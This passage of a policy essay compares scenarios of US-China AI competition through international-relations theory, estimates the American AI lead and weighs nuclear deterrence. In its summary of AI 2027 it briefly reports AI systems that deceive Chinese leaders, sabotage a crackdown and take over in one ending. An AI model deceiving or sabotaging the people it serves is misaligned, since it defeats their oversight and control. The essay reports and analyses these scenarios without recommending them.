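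The same device leads to extinction in one branch and peace in the other, depending on whether the American AI is aligned. Alignment is a technical matter outside the scope of both hegemonic stability theory and power transition theory.

In 2030 protests break out in China, its AI systems sabotage the crackdown, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. Other countries then join a UN-branded world government that the United States plainly controls. So the good ending is hegemonic, and for the Chinese government it is everything the hawks of 2027 feared. If Chinese leaders had foreseen it, they would have had a strong reason to fight while the two countries were still evenly matched. They don't foresee it because their own AI deceives them.

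American dominance therefore depends on China failing to align its AI, but peace may not depend on that. A loyal DeepCent-2 could have negotiated honestly. The decoy treaty, which gives both countries nearly everything they want, could then have been the real one, and the same chips would have protected China.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't recommend this ending. They call it their best guess at how people might muddle through, and they leave open whether the committee would ever give up its power. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe both of the scenario's endings as bad, one as extinction and the other as an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2027* says that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and invites them to describe in ten pages what they do want. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, published thirteen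 months later, are a partial answer.

### A successor that gives up the lead

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends an ending instead of forecasting one. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen says the aim is to spread development over many years, "maybe a decade or so," instead of one.

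According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and then the whole world temporarily stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under a joint regime called Total Research Transparency, which requires leading companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some writing to the new scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime the linchpin of the plan.

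Publishing the algorithms would erase much of the American lead in models. The United States would still have more chips, but it would put them where China could stop them. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes this arrangement, which the plan calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Nearly all American data centers would be in Mongolia, which borders China, and Chinese data centers would be in Canada. American chips would also need encrypted messages from China to keep running.

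This plan is closest to balance-of-power theory, because each side is safe as long as it can hurt the other. It also meets Ikenberry's requirement that a leader limit itself credibly. It drops the single dominant state of hegemonic stability theory but keeps the theory's reasoning about size. Snidal pointed out in his critique that a few large states can supply a public good together if each gains enough from it. If the United States and China would each lose enormously from an uncontrolled superintelligence, both have a selfish reason to accept the sacrifices of delay.

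The arrangement addresses the preventive-war problem by making it hard for either country to pull ahead suddenly, but a breakdown would be dangerous. The "dry tinder" in Forethought's title is the material for an intelligence explosion that builds up during the delay. A country that broke out of the deal after several years could then advance far faster than it could have without a deal. Forethought thinks this is a minor drawback for people who are nearly certain that the default path ends in disaster, but a major one for people who put the risk of extinction at 10 percent and expect a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion. In Powell's terms, large, sudden shifts in power lead states to attack, and the longer the deal lasts, the larger the one-time shift that breaking it would bring. Enforcement would therefore have to become more reliable every year just to keep the danger constant.

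In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the plan's deterrent would be reliable even at the start. Nuclear submarines keep the peace partly because they can survive an attack, which data centers in Mongolia could not. A government that feared losing the data centers might therefore seize or destroy something first, perhaps because of a false alarm. Friedman adds that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though they are countries with their own interests.

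The plan's good ending also needs both governments to sign the treaty. A list of possible failures in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* begins with the treaty falling through. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan seems to assume American political leaders will have adopted the safety community's view of AI by 2028. They would need that view to see a reason to give China a switch for American chips, and the president in *AI 2027* never sees such a reason.

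### The scenarios side by side

The table applies the five questions to each scenario. The last column is a judgment about which theory fits best, and few authors would describe their scenario in those terms.

| Scenario | Gap | What the follower does | Why it accepts the rules | Why the leader chooses safety | Enforcement | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | US lead grows until it is decisive | May attempt sabotage or a first strike | It knows it has lost, and the US offers non-interference and shared benefits | Fear of losing control of AI, and a hope for responsible leadership | US military superiority | Coercive hegemonic stability, with a warning about preventive war |
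| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Democratic coalition ahead, at first perhaps only for a time | Becomes isolated and stops competing | It gains more by joining than by facing a stronger opponent | Hope for very wise decisions | Access to benefits, backed by force | Hegemonic stability, partly benevolent and partly coercive |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | US ahead by two months, then three | Asks for a pause, then arms itself | AIs propose a treaty | It doesn't | A shared AI that serves neither country | Preventive-war pressure until the AIs take over |
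| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Two months, then none, then a growing US lead | Asks for a slowdown, hacks and sabotages, considers war, then arms itself | Its own AI deceives it | Public anger and fear of its own AI | Treaty-bound AI and chips, then a US-controlled world government | Preventive-war pressure, then a hegemony that AIs arrange |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Rivals prevent a decisive gap | Threatens sabotage | Each side can wreck the other's projects | Fear of sabotage | The same threat, plus inspections | Balance of power, built on the preventive-war argument |
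| Anthropic, first 2028 scenario | US ahead by 12 to 24 months and pulling away | Falls back on a few autocratic customers, with no attack | It has reasons to cooperate on governance and trade | Less pressure to rush | Control of chips and of most of the world market | Hegemonic stability |
| Anthropic, second 2028 scenario | A few months | Adopts AI faster, sells it cheaply and hacks infrastructure | It doesn't, and helps to shape the rules itself | Competition makes safety harder | None on American terms | Hegemonic stability without a hegemon, plus the fear of parity |
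| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | Shared research keeps it narrow | Signs a verified deal | It helps to write them and can punish violations | Fear of an uncontrolled superintelligence | Each side can disable the other's compute | Balance of power with credible restraint |

Anthropic's second scenario is harder to classify than the table suggests, because Anthropic describes it in two ways. The introduction describes Chinese companies catching up and "even overtaking America," but the scenario itself keeps them slightly behind. Overtaking most concerned Organski, and the scenario would be a power transition in his sense if overtaking in AI led to overtaking in national power. If China stays second and profits from wider adoption of AI, it is a commercial and political rival, but the theory gives no special reason to expect a war with it until its overall power nears America's. Anthropic calls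 a neck-and-neck race "destabilizing," but it mainly fears that such a race would lead to careless AI development and the spread of authoritarian rules.

No follower physically attacks an American data center in any of these scenarios, although several include the threat of an attack. In *AI 2027*, China steals model weights and, in the slowdown ending, hacks and sabotages OpenBrain, but it does not go to war. Anthropic's first scenario describes a rapidly growing American lead without raising the possibility of a preventive attack, so it is a good example of how a single premise can shape a scenario.

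### Adding preventive war to Anthropic's good scenario

Suppose the technical events in the first scenario happen as Anthropic describes, including the US lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The only change is that Chinese leaders expect to lose relative power and are willing to act before that happens.

Anthropic's paper already contains much of what this premise needs. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese labs worry about falling further behind for lack of compute. It expects a government to be able to field a new AI capability in weeks instead of years, a shift too sudden to leave time for renegotiation. It also describes 2026 as very likely the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI and warns that the chance to secure a lead may not last. Anthropic means this as advice to Washington, but officials in Beijing can also read it, and they face the same deadline.

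Powell's formula gives a rough idea of what China might do. Suppose China could expect to win 40 percent of the disputed benefits by fighting today, but only 20 percent once the American lead is in place. If the discount factor is again 0.9 and the fall happens in a single step, China attacks when an attack would cost it less than about 0.63, out of a stream of benefits worth 10. If the fall happens in two equal steps, the limit for the first is about 0.16. A war with the United States would cost far more than either limit. A cyberattack might not, although the true limits for sabotage would be even lower because it would only delay the American lead.

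Adding the premise therefore leads first to more theft and sabotage, not a world war. China would try to steal model weights in 2026 or 2027 because it could no longer use distillation to copy models more cheaply. Attacks on power supplies, cooling systems and training data might follow. Pressure on Taiwan would be more dangerous but could disrupt the entire American supply of advanced chips at once.

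These attacks would shrink the lead. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks and the precautions they force on DeepCent slow the company by 25 percent and later by 40 percent. Suppose Chinese attacks slowed American labs by as much for two years, during which the American lead would otherwise have grown from 6 months to 18. The lead would then be 12 months with a 25 percent slowdown, or about 8 with a 40 percent one. The United States would probably retaliate and slow China too, which would restore some of the lead but raise the risk of a wider war.

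The lead would also be harder to use for safety. In Anthropic's version it gives democracies breathing room, but here labs would need part of that time to defend themselves, and a government under attack would find it difficult to tell its companies to stop for six months. China could also threaten Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands for taking part in the controls, because they all make essential parts of the chip supply chain. Anthropic expects the American advantage to attract partners, but some of these allies might want firm American protection before tightening the controls further.

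The preventive-war premise mainly changes the order of events. Anthropic calls a lead a prerequisite for getting favorable terms from authoritarian states. But if China might attack as the lead grows, the most important talks have to happen while the lead is still small, because their purpose is to prevent that attack.

The good ending would then need an American offer in 2026 or 2027 that included something China could keep even after falling two years behind, most obviously a working nuclear deterrent. It would help if the lead grew slowly enough for the two governments to adjust their terms, though a slower pace conflicts with the advice to break away this year. Washington would also get worse terms than Anthropic hopes for.

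Anthropic could accept these changes more easily than Aschenbrenner could. Its first scenario doesn't require the United States to be able to overcome China's nuclear forces, so an American promise to leave those forces alone would barely change it. Aschenbrenner's scenario depends on an American advantage so large that China's nuclear deterrent no longer protects the country.

### Taking preventive war out of *Superintelligence Strategy*

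The reverse change keeps the technical facts of *Superintelligence Strategy* but assumes a rival that falls behind never attacks. The United States then starts building superintelligence in plain view, and China doesn't try to stop it.

MAIM then fails because there is no threat to enforce it. There is no reason to build data centers far from cities or to leave them undefended. China also loses the leverage to get inspectors into American sites. The danger of war between the two countries falls sharply. The United States keeps developing AI and, if its engineers succeed, gets the "strategic monopoly" that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted to prevent.

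One part of their proposal, that governments track advanced chips to keep them from terrorists, would still work if the United States were dominant. Every country gains from this, and the United States could enforce it alone, much as Kindleberger's leader pays for a service that others enjoy.

Under the preventive-war premise, China has reason to sabotage an American system that looks as if it might escape control, which puts an outside check on a reckless American project. Without that check, the good ending needs an American project that stops itself when it sees danger and a government that sets fair rules although nobody can make it do so. *Situational Awareness* relies on these conditions, and Hendrycks and his co-authors designed their proposal to avoid relying on them.

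### The missing step

In both substitutions, the good ending comes to depend on the United States binding itself before its advantage becomes decisive, in a way that China can believe and that will still hold afterwards. Neither source explains this restraint. Under the preventive-war premise, China needs this assurance before it will let the lead grow. Without the premise, China may let the lead grow anyway, but the safety rules would amount to simple domination if the United States gave no such assurance.

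The same step is missing from the other good endings that rely on an American lead. Aschenbrenner describes what the United States would promise, and Amodei describes what other countries would gain by joining, but neither explains why the United States would keep its word. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* does include a binding guarantee, but superintelligent AIs design it, and the Chinese government falls less than two years later.

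*Superintelligence Strategy* and *AI 2040* don't need the step in this form, because they try to stop any country from getting a decisive lead. They instead need the leading country to commit earlier to staying vulnerable to the one behind. That commitment might be easier to enforce, since China could still punish a violation, but it is probably harder to get an American president to accept. In both endings of *AI 2027*, China asks for a deal while it is still strong enough to fight, and Washington chooses to keep its lead instead.

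## Would an AI lead be large, lasting and decisive?

Washington's refusal to bargain away its lead makes sense only if the lead is worth more than a deal. That depends on how far ahead the United States is, how long it can stay ahead, and what the advantage lets it do to a rival with nuclear weapons. Anthropic's good scenario requires a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and Aschenbrenner's requires one that can overcome China's nuclear deterrent. Most estimates in 2026 put the actual lead at six to nine months.

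### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines test results into a single Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, came out on December 1, 2025, with a score of 144.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the same score eight months earlier, at the end of March.

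Other estimates are close to this. In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That month the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which the company ranked between two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai stressed coding, while CAISI also tested science and mathematics.

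Some shorter estimates measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. For cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute's July estimate of this lag was four to seven months. Many open-weight models are Chinese, but OpenAI has released one too, and Alibaba keeps its Qwen3-Max closed, so these figures don't measure a gap between countries.

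Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the gap between the US and China has "effectively closed." Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7 percent in March. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a similar figure, around 3 percent. But a small difference in scores can represent a long lag. DeepSeek-V3.2 was only 6 percent below the best American model of the day on Epoch's index, but eight months behind it.

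Estimates in months also have problems. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, labs release models at irregular intervals, so the estimate depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the American model just above or just below it. The scores are also uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 is about six points wide, and the top score has been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, the interval spans about five months of progress, which is most of the gap.

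Release dates probably understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead. The gap may also be growing. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested it could reach nine months.

Adding two months for unreleased models to the nine-month gap would give 11 months, still just short of the bottom of Anthropic's range. The top of the range is well beyond the widest gap Epoch has recorded since 2023. The best test would be to give both countries' unreleased models the same secret problems, but labs have little reason to allow that. Without such a test, analysts can check whether the gap stays above 12 months after each major Chinese release, since it always widens a little while China's next model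 is in training.

### What a lead in months is worth

Researchers often measure a model by the length of task it can complete, meaning the time a skilled person would need to do it. If that length doubles every four months, the leader can complete tasks twice as long as its rival can with a 4-month lead, 8 times as long with a 12-month lead, and 64 times as long with a 24-month lead. If doubling is slower, the same lead produces a much smaller difference in task length.

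| Lead | Ratio if task length doubles every 4 months | Ratio if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 2 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 64 | 11 |

With the faster doubling and a 12-month lead, American models could do tasks that take a person 80 hours, or two working weeks, when Chinese models could do tasks that take ten hours.

That ratio of 8 doesn't measure relative national power. A model that can finish a task eight times as long doesn't produce eight times as much, and much useful work consists of short tasks that both countries' models can do. Total output also depends on how many copies of a model a country can run, which depends on its chips and electricity. Companies and armies also have to put the models to use, and although an AI might design a better missile in a week, a factory still has to build it.

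A lead is also temporary unless it grows. If China is 12 months behind, the United States has each new capability to itself for a year. That might be long enough for a cyberattack but far too short to build an interceptor for every Chinese missile.

### What keeps China close

Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier with far less computing power. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute, the institute thinks this should produce a lead of about 13 months, half of which it thinks Chinese labs have closed through distillation.

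These figures allow a rough check on Anthropic's scenario. If a compute ratio of 16 gives a lead of 13 months, and every doubling of the ratio adds the same amount of time, each doubling adds a little over three months. A 24-month lead would then require a ratio of about 170. The elevenfold advantage Anthropic hopes to get from tighter controls would give a lead of about 11 months, though the two studies may count compute differently. Chips alone might therefore bring the United States only close to the bottom of Anthropic's range, even if distillation stopped completely. A two-year lead would probably require AI that speeds up its own development.

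Experts disagree about how much distillation matters. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, says distillation gives a model a very good start in reasoning but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. If so, stopping it would add less than six months to the American lead.

Ideas also spread in ways that export controls don't cover. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes researchers gossiping, changing jobs and working out a rival's methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Just learning that something is possible can persuade other labs to try it. Followers also save money by waiting, because the training data that American labs buy at a premium often costs much less a few months later. A single theft of model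 weights, like the one in the *AI 2027* scenario, could erase most of a lead at once.

American companies and the US government are now testing how much of this they can stop. Anthropic says early evidence indicates that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites anonymous sources who say both measures are having an effect. Z.ai has missed its November target for GLM-5.5. Moonshot, another leading Chinese lab, usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

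Both companies are adapting. Moonshot has started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, and it plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Z.ai released a smaller model that it says performs as well as one three or four times the size. Hiding a model's reasoning only partly protects its coding ability from being copied, since customers can still see the model's actions and test the code it writes.

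One source expects Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027. If it is still about seven months behind, the restrictions will have done little to widen the lead. If it is more than a year behind, the Institute for Progress will look roughly right. It will be hard to tell which measure was responsible, because both took effect at about the same time.

### When a lead feeds itself

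All of this assumes that China can keep catching up in the usual ways. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma of RAND examines when it no longer could. Sytsma models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when these gaps widen one another faster than imitation and investment close them.

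The simplest version assumes enough hardware for everyone and needs only two equations. In them, x is the gap in technology between the blocs and z is the gap in use, with zero meaning the blocs are level.

yearly change in x = ax + bz

yearly change in z = gx + hz

The numbers a and h describe how each gap would change on its own. Both are negative if ideas leak and latecomers catch up. The number b measures how much wide use improves a bloc's AI, for example by producing data, and g measures how much improvements in the AI widen its use. If a and h are negative, a lead grows only when b times g is greater than a times h.

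Suppose each gap would shrink by 20 percent a year on its own, so a and h are both −0.2 and their product is 0.04. If b and g are each 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead shrinks toward zero. If they are each 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead eventually grows by about 10 percent a year, even though ideas leak as fast as before. In an intelligence explosion, a is positive because better AI helps to build better AI, and the lead grows even if b and g are zero.

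A chip shortage slows the leader at first by limiting how much AI it can use. But the leader earns more and can spend the money on hardware, which lets it use more AI and learn more from it. American companies already have much more money to reinvest. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

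Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, simulating 20 years each time and giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about 21 percent of the runs, the gap tended to close. In about 51 percent, the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income. In the other 28 percent, incomes diverged so slowly that after 20 years the leader's was only about 30 percent higher on average.

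The length of the head start made almost no difference to whether the gap closed, but mainly affected how extreme the result was. When investment responded quickly, going from a 3-month to a 24-month head start raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46 to 62 percent. If the model is right, whether AI has started to accelerate its own development matters more than whether the United States is 7 or 12 months ahead.

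The 51 percent figure depends heavily on the values that Sytsma allowed, so it is not a probability. He let the parameter *a* range from −0.3 to 0.5, which meant that about five eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion built in. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Only about 5 percent of the remaining runs reached a hundredfold gap.

No historical evidence supports the upper limit of 0.5. Sytsma gets it by assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives leaks and imitation. If only a tenth survived, the limit would be about 0.2. The dispute over distillation is partly about how much of the advantage would survive.

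The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that AI developers can control it, and it leaves out alliances. Even so, runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, so they don't support the idea that a lead must become overwhelming by 2028. A much smaller gap might be enough for some purposes.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the gap had reached fivefold. A strong effort to slow the leader's research and limit its hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of cases with one. Such efforts worked better when they started earlier. He recommends tracking how fast each side puts AI to use, how much income it reinvests in hardware, and how much its models improve through use. If the gap between the two sides' models kept widening while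 the compute ratio stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the lead had become self-reinforcing.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

Economic dominance would not necessarily let the United States dictate terms to a country that could destroy American cities. Sytsma says the economic advantage he describes doesn't imply the power to coerce. James Fearon, whose work on bargaining underlies the preventive-war argument, thinks that even AGI would leave nuclear deterrence intact. He makes the case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

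Fearon contends that AGI would provide neither a perfect defense nor a reliable "splendid first strike," an attack that destroys an enemy's nuclear forces before it can use them. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody could test a plan for either under real conditions. A rival can also respond by building decoys, moving its weapons at random, disconnecting their controls from outside networks and finding other ways to deliver warheads. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons and stir up unrest.

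Stopping every Chinese warhead would require near-perfect reliability. Suppose China had 300 warheads that could reach the United States, and American attacks and defenses had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. On average three would get through, and the chance of stopping all 300 would be about 5 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of stopping them all, the United States would need about a 99.98 percent chance of stopping each one.

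People who expect a decisive advantage reply that a superintelligence might find a countermeasure that no human can foresee. This is more plausible if the whole force has a common weakness, such as its command network. Disabling the network might stop all 300 warheads, and the calculation would no longer apply. But a single flaw in the American plan could just as easily leave all 300 usable, and a president would have to risk several cities on an AI's prediction about something that had never happened.

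Neither Fearon nor his critics can prove their case, because no one can describe the unknown weapon in dispute or rule it out. If China were 12 months behind, Chinese AI could also look for weaknesses in China's forces and fix some of them. Fearon's argument is therefore strong against the kind of lead Anthropic expects, but weaker if only one country has superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison doesn't help much with this question, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

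Exercises in which the United States reliably tracked submarines, or interceptors cheap enough to outnumber missiles, would count against Fearon's argument. Governments would try to keep the tracking secret. Outsiders might notice China building many more warheads or putting them on higher alert, but that would only show that Chinese leaders were worried. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe, even when they are mistaken.

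### Invention and adoption

Outside war, a country benefits most from a lead in AI if it uses AI widely. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that adoption across the economy has mattered more than invention in past contests between great powers. Technologies such as machine tools and electricity took decades to raise productivity, because thousands of companies had to learn to use them. The countries that gained most had many ordinary engineers and good links between universities and industry.

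In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States pulled ahead economically. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and standardized parts through many American industries. Japan dominated consumer electronics and important parts of the chip industry in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which was better at spreading computers through the rest of its economy.

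If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in models matters much less than Aschenbrenner and Amodei think. China could gain more from second-best models by putting them into more factories and offices. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, links China's open AI strategy to its industrial dominance. In Anthropic's second scenario for 2028, China also adopts AI faster. But Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them, so his theory doesn't necessarily favor China.

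AI might also break the pattern. Earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to reorganize their work around them, and sufficiently capable AI could do much of that reorganizing itself. Adoption would then depend more on chips, where the United States is far ahead. Ding's account fits today's AI better than it fits the AGI in Sytsma's model, which can do any job a person can. Surveys of how many companies have tried AI can't settle the matter. If the country with the best models turns out not to be the one that uses AI most widely, comparing their productivity growth would give better evidence.

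### Two measures of power

China could gain on the United States in overall output while falling further behind in AI. Suppose its economy is 80 percent as large as the American one, the usual threshold for parity, and grows by 4.5 percent a year against 2 percent. China would then catch up in about nine years. If AI adds three percentage points to American growth and only one to Chinese growth, catching up takes about 47 years. If China adopts AI so well that it also gains three points, it catches up in nine or ten years despite having worse models.

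Combining output and AI in one measure doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody has to decide how much each counts, and nobody has a good reason to make AI 10 percent of the measure rather than 15. Suppose China has 90 percent of American output but only an eighth of American AI capability, the ratio calculated earlier for a 12-month lead. With AI at 10 percent of the measure, China has about 82 percent of American power and has reached parity, but with AI at 15 percent, it has about 78 percent and falls short.

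*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* avoids the choice by counting AI only through its effects on the theory's existing measures of power. The drawback is that these measures can lag, since a new model might give its owner a dangerous cyberweapon this year but take ten years to measurably affect economic output.

The choice of measure also affects hegemonic stability theory and power transition theory differently. A state can dominate one field without dominating the world economy. If the United States controlled the best models and most of the advanced chips, it might be able to supply or enforce rules for AI, as hegemonic stability theory requires. Power transition theory is based on total power, so if China's output were close to America's, the theory would imply a risk of war. Both theories could be right at the same time, with the United States able to write the rules for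 AI just as China became strong enough to fight over them.

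## Do shifts in power lead states to attack?

How states behave when power is shifting partly determines whether China would fight over American rules for AI, or attack before the United States could impose them. Political scientists have tested power transition theory and the preventive-war argument against several centuries of wars, but they have few cases, and even fewer that resemble a race to superintelligence. The closest are attacks on nuclear programs, in which one government tries to stop another from getting a weapon that would change the balance of power between them.

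### Overtaking and war

In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler tested their theory on the years from 1860 to 1975. They counted only the largest wars between major powers, which left the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. They divided the years into periods of about 20 years and, within each, paired the states strong enough to compete for first place, which gave them 20 pairs.

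| Relationship between the two states | Pairs that stayed at peace | Pairs that fought |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

Pairs of states fought major wars only when one was overtaking the other, not when they were merely equal in power. Half of the pairs in which one state was overtaking the other went to war.

The result is striking, but it rests on only four wars. If five independent wars had fallen at random on the 20 pairs, all five would have landed on overtaking pairs less than 2 percent of the time. But the table's five entries come from four wars, so at least one war is counted more than once. If the five entries amount to three separate events, the chance of getting this pattern by luck is about 10 percent. Organski and Kugler also left the United States out of the main group of contenders until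 after 1945 because it had taken little part in European alliances, so its peaceful overtaking of Britain doesn't count against the theory.

DiCicco and Levy criticized the research that followed the first test. They used a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought it was a bad sign if a theory's supporters kept adjusting it to fit awkward findings without predicting anything new. One such adjustment moved the challenger's attack from before it overtook the leading state to afterward. A theory that allows either timing is little help in working out which year of an AI race would be the most dangerous.

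Later researchers enlarged the sample. Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama (1988) included all the major powers since 1816 and again found that overtaking made war more likely. Woosang Kim went back to 1648 and added the strength of each side's allies. He found that war was most likely when the two sides were about equal and the challenger was dissatisfied. But he and James Morrow (1992) found no clear effect of the challenger's growth rate. In *Regions of War and Peace* (2002), Douglas Lemke found a similar pattern among neighboring states in several parts of the world, though it was weaker in Africa.

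Kim and Morrow's finding seems to count against the preventive-war argument, in which the speed of a shift matters. But that argument depends on what leaders expect, and growth rates measure only what happened. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson (2015) instead estimated how large a shift leaders could have foreseen, and found that larger expected shifts made war more likely. The two results are compatible if leaders often fail to foresee how fast their rivals will grow.

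Lebow and Valentino found that since 1648, wars had caused power transitions more often than transitions had caused wars. Germany's defeat in 1945, for example, did far more to make the United States and the Soviet Union the leading powers than any difference in growth rates in the 1930s.

### Allison's 16 cases

People outside the field are most likely to know the figure from Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017). Allison counted 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The four peaceful cases were Spain's rise past Portugal, America's rise past Britain, the Cold War, and Germany's growing influence in Europe since the 1990s.

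Critics object that Allison had no consistent rule for choosing cases. The ruling power dominates the world in some cases but only a region in others. Japan in 1941 counts as a rising power that threatened the United States, although its economy was roughly a fifth as large, far from parity in Organski's sense. Steve Chan, a longtime critic of power transition theory, has argued that great powers often entered these wars because of their smaller allies' quarrels. Because there are only 16 cases, dropping three disputed wars and adding four peaceful transitions would reduce the share that ended in war from 75 percent to 53 percent.

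Allison's list also doesn't show how often great powers fought when neither was overtaking the other. In early modern Europe they fought almost constantly, so a rate of 75 percent might have been normal for any pair of rivals over several decades.

Both cases since 1945 stayed peaceful, compared with only two of the 14 before then. Germany's rise within the European Union is weak evidence about military rivalry, so the Cold War is the one useful case, but it does suggest that nuclear weapons made war less likely. In *Understanding change in times of crises*, He, Wivel and colleagues (2026), including T. V. Paul, a scholar of peaceful change, expect the United States to decline relative to China without a major war between them. They point to nuclear deterrence and to military technology that favors defenders. In 1914 many leaders expected a short war that the attacker would win, which few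 can believe today. Governments also have more ways to compete without fighting, such as economic pressure and forming coalitions inside international institutions. The researchers still think crises and regional wars are possible, including over Taiwan.

They mention one development that could upset this forecast, which is a single great power or coalition gaining a monopoly on a foolproof offensive capability. They think this is unlikely in the near term because advanced technology spreads quickly. But Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have almost exactly this kind of monopoly. Their optimism applies to a world in which AI leads are short and rivals keep up, and they would be less confident if his plan were working.

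### Attacks on nuclear programs

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its leaders knew that the Soviets were trying to build them, and some officials and generals favored attacking first. The debate became more open after the Soviet test. In 1950 the Air Force suspended Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week. The government considered preventive war that year and rejected it, and Eisenhower's administration ruled it out again in 1954. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response, and many officials also thought it would be wrong to start such a war.

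The United States next worried about China's nuclear program. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against it or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study the following year concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

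By 1969 China and the Soviet Union were fighting on their border. That August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear facilities. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing in October. The Soviet Union never attacked, but the threat helped persuade China to agree to talks.

Other governments did attack. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

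| Possible attacker and target | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | No | Some officials favored an attack, but the government didn't attack |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1950–54 | Yes | Two administrations rejected preventive war |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | No | Washington sounded out Moscow, then let the test go ahead |
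| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Yes, a small number | Moscow threatened an attack, then negotiated |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | No | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | No | Israel destroyed the reactor |
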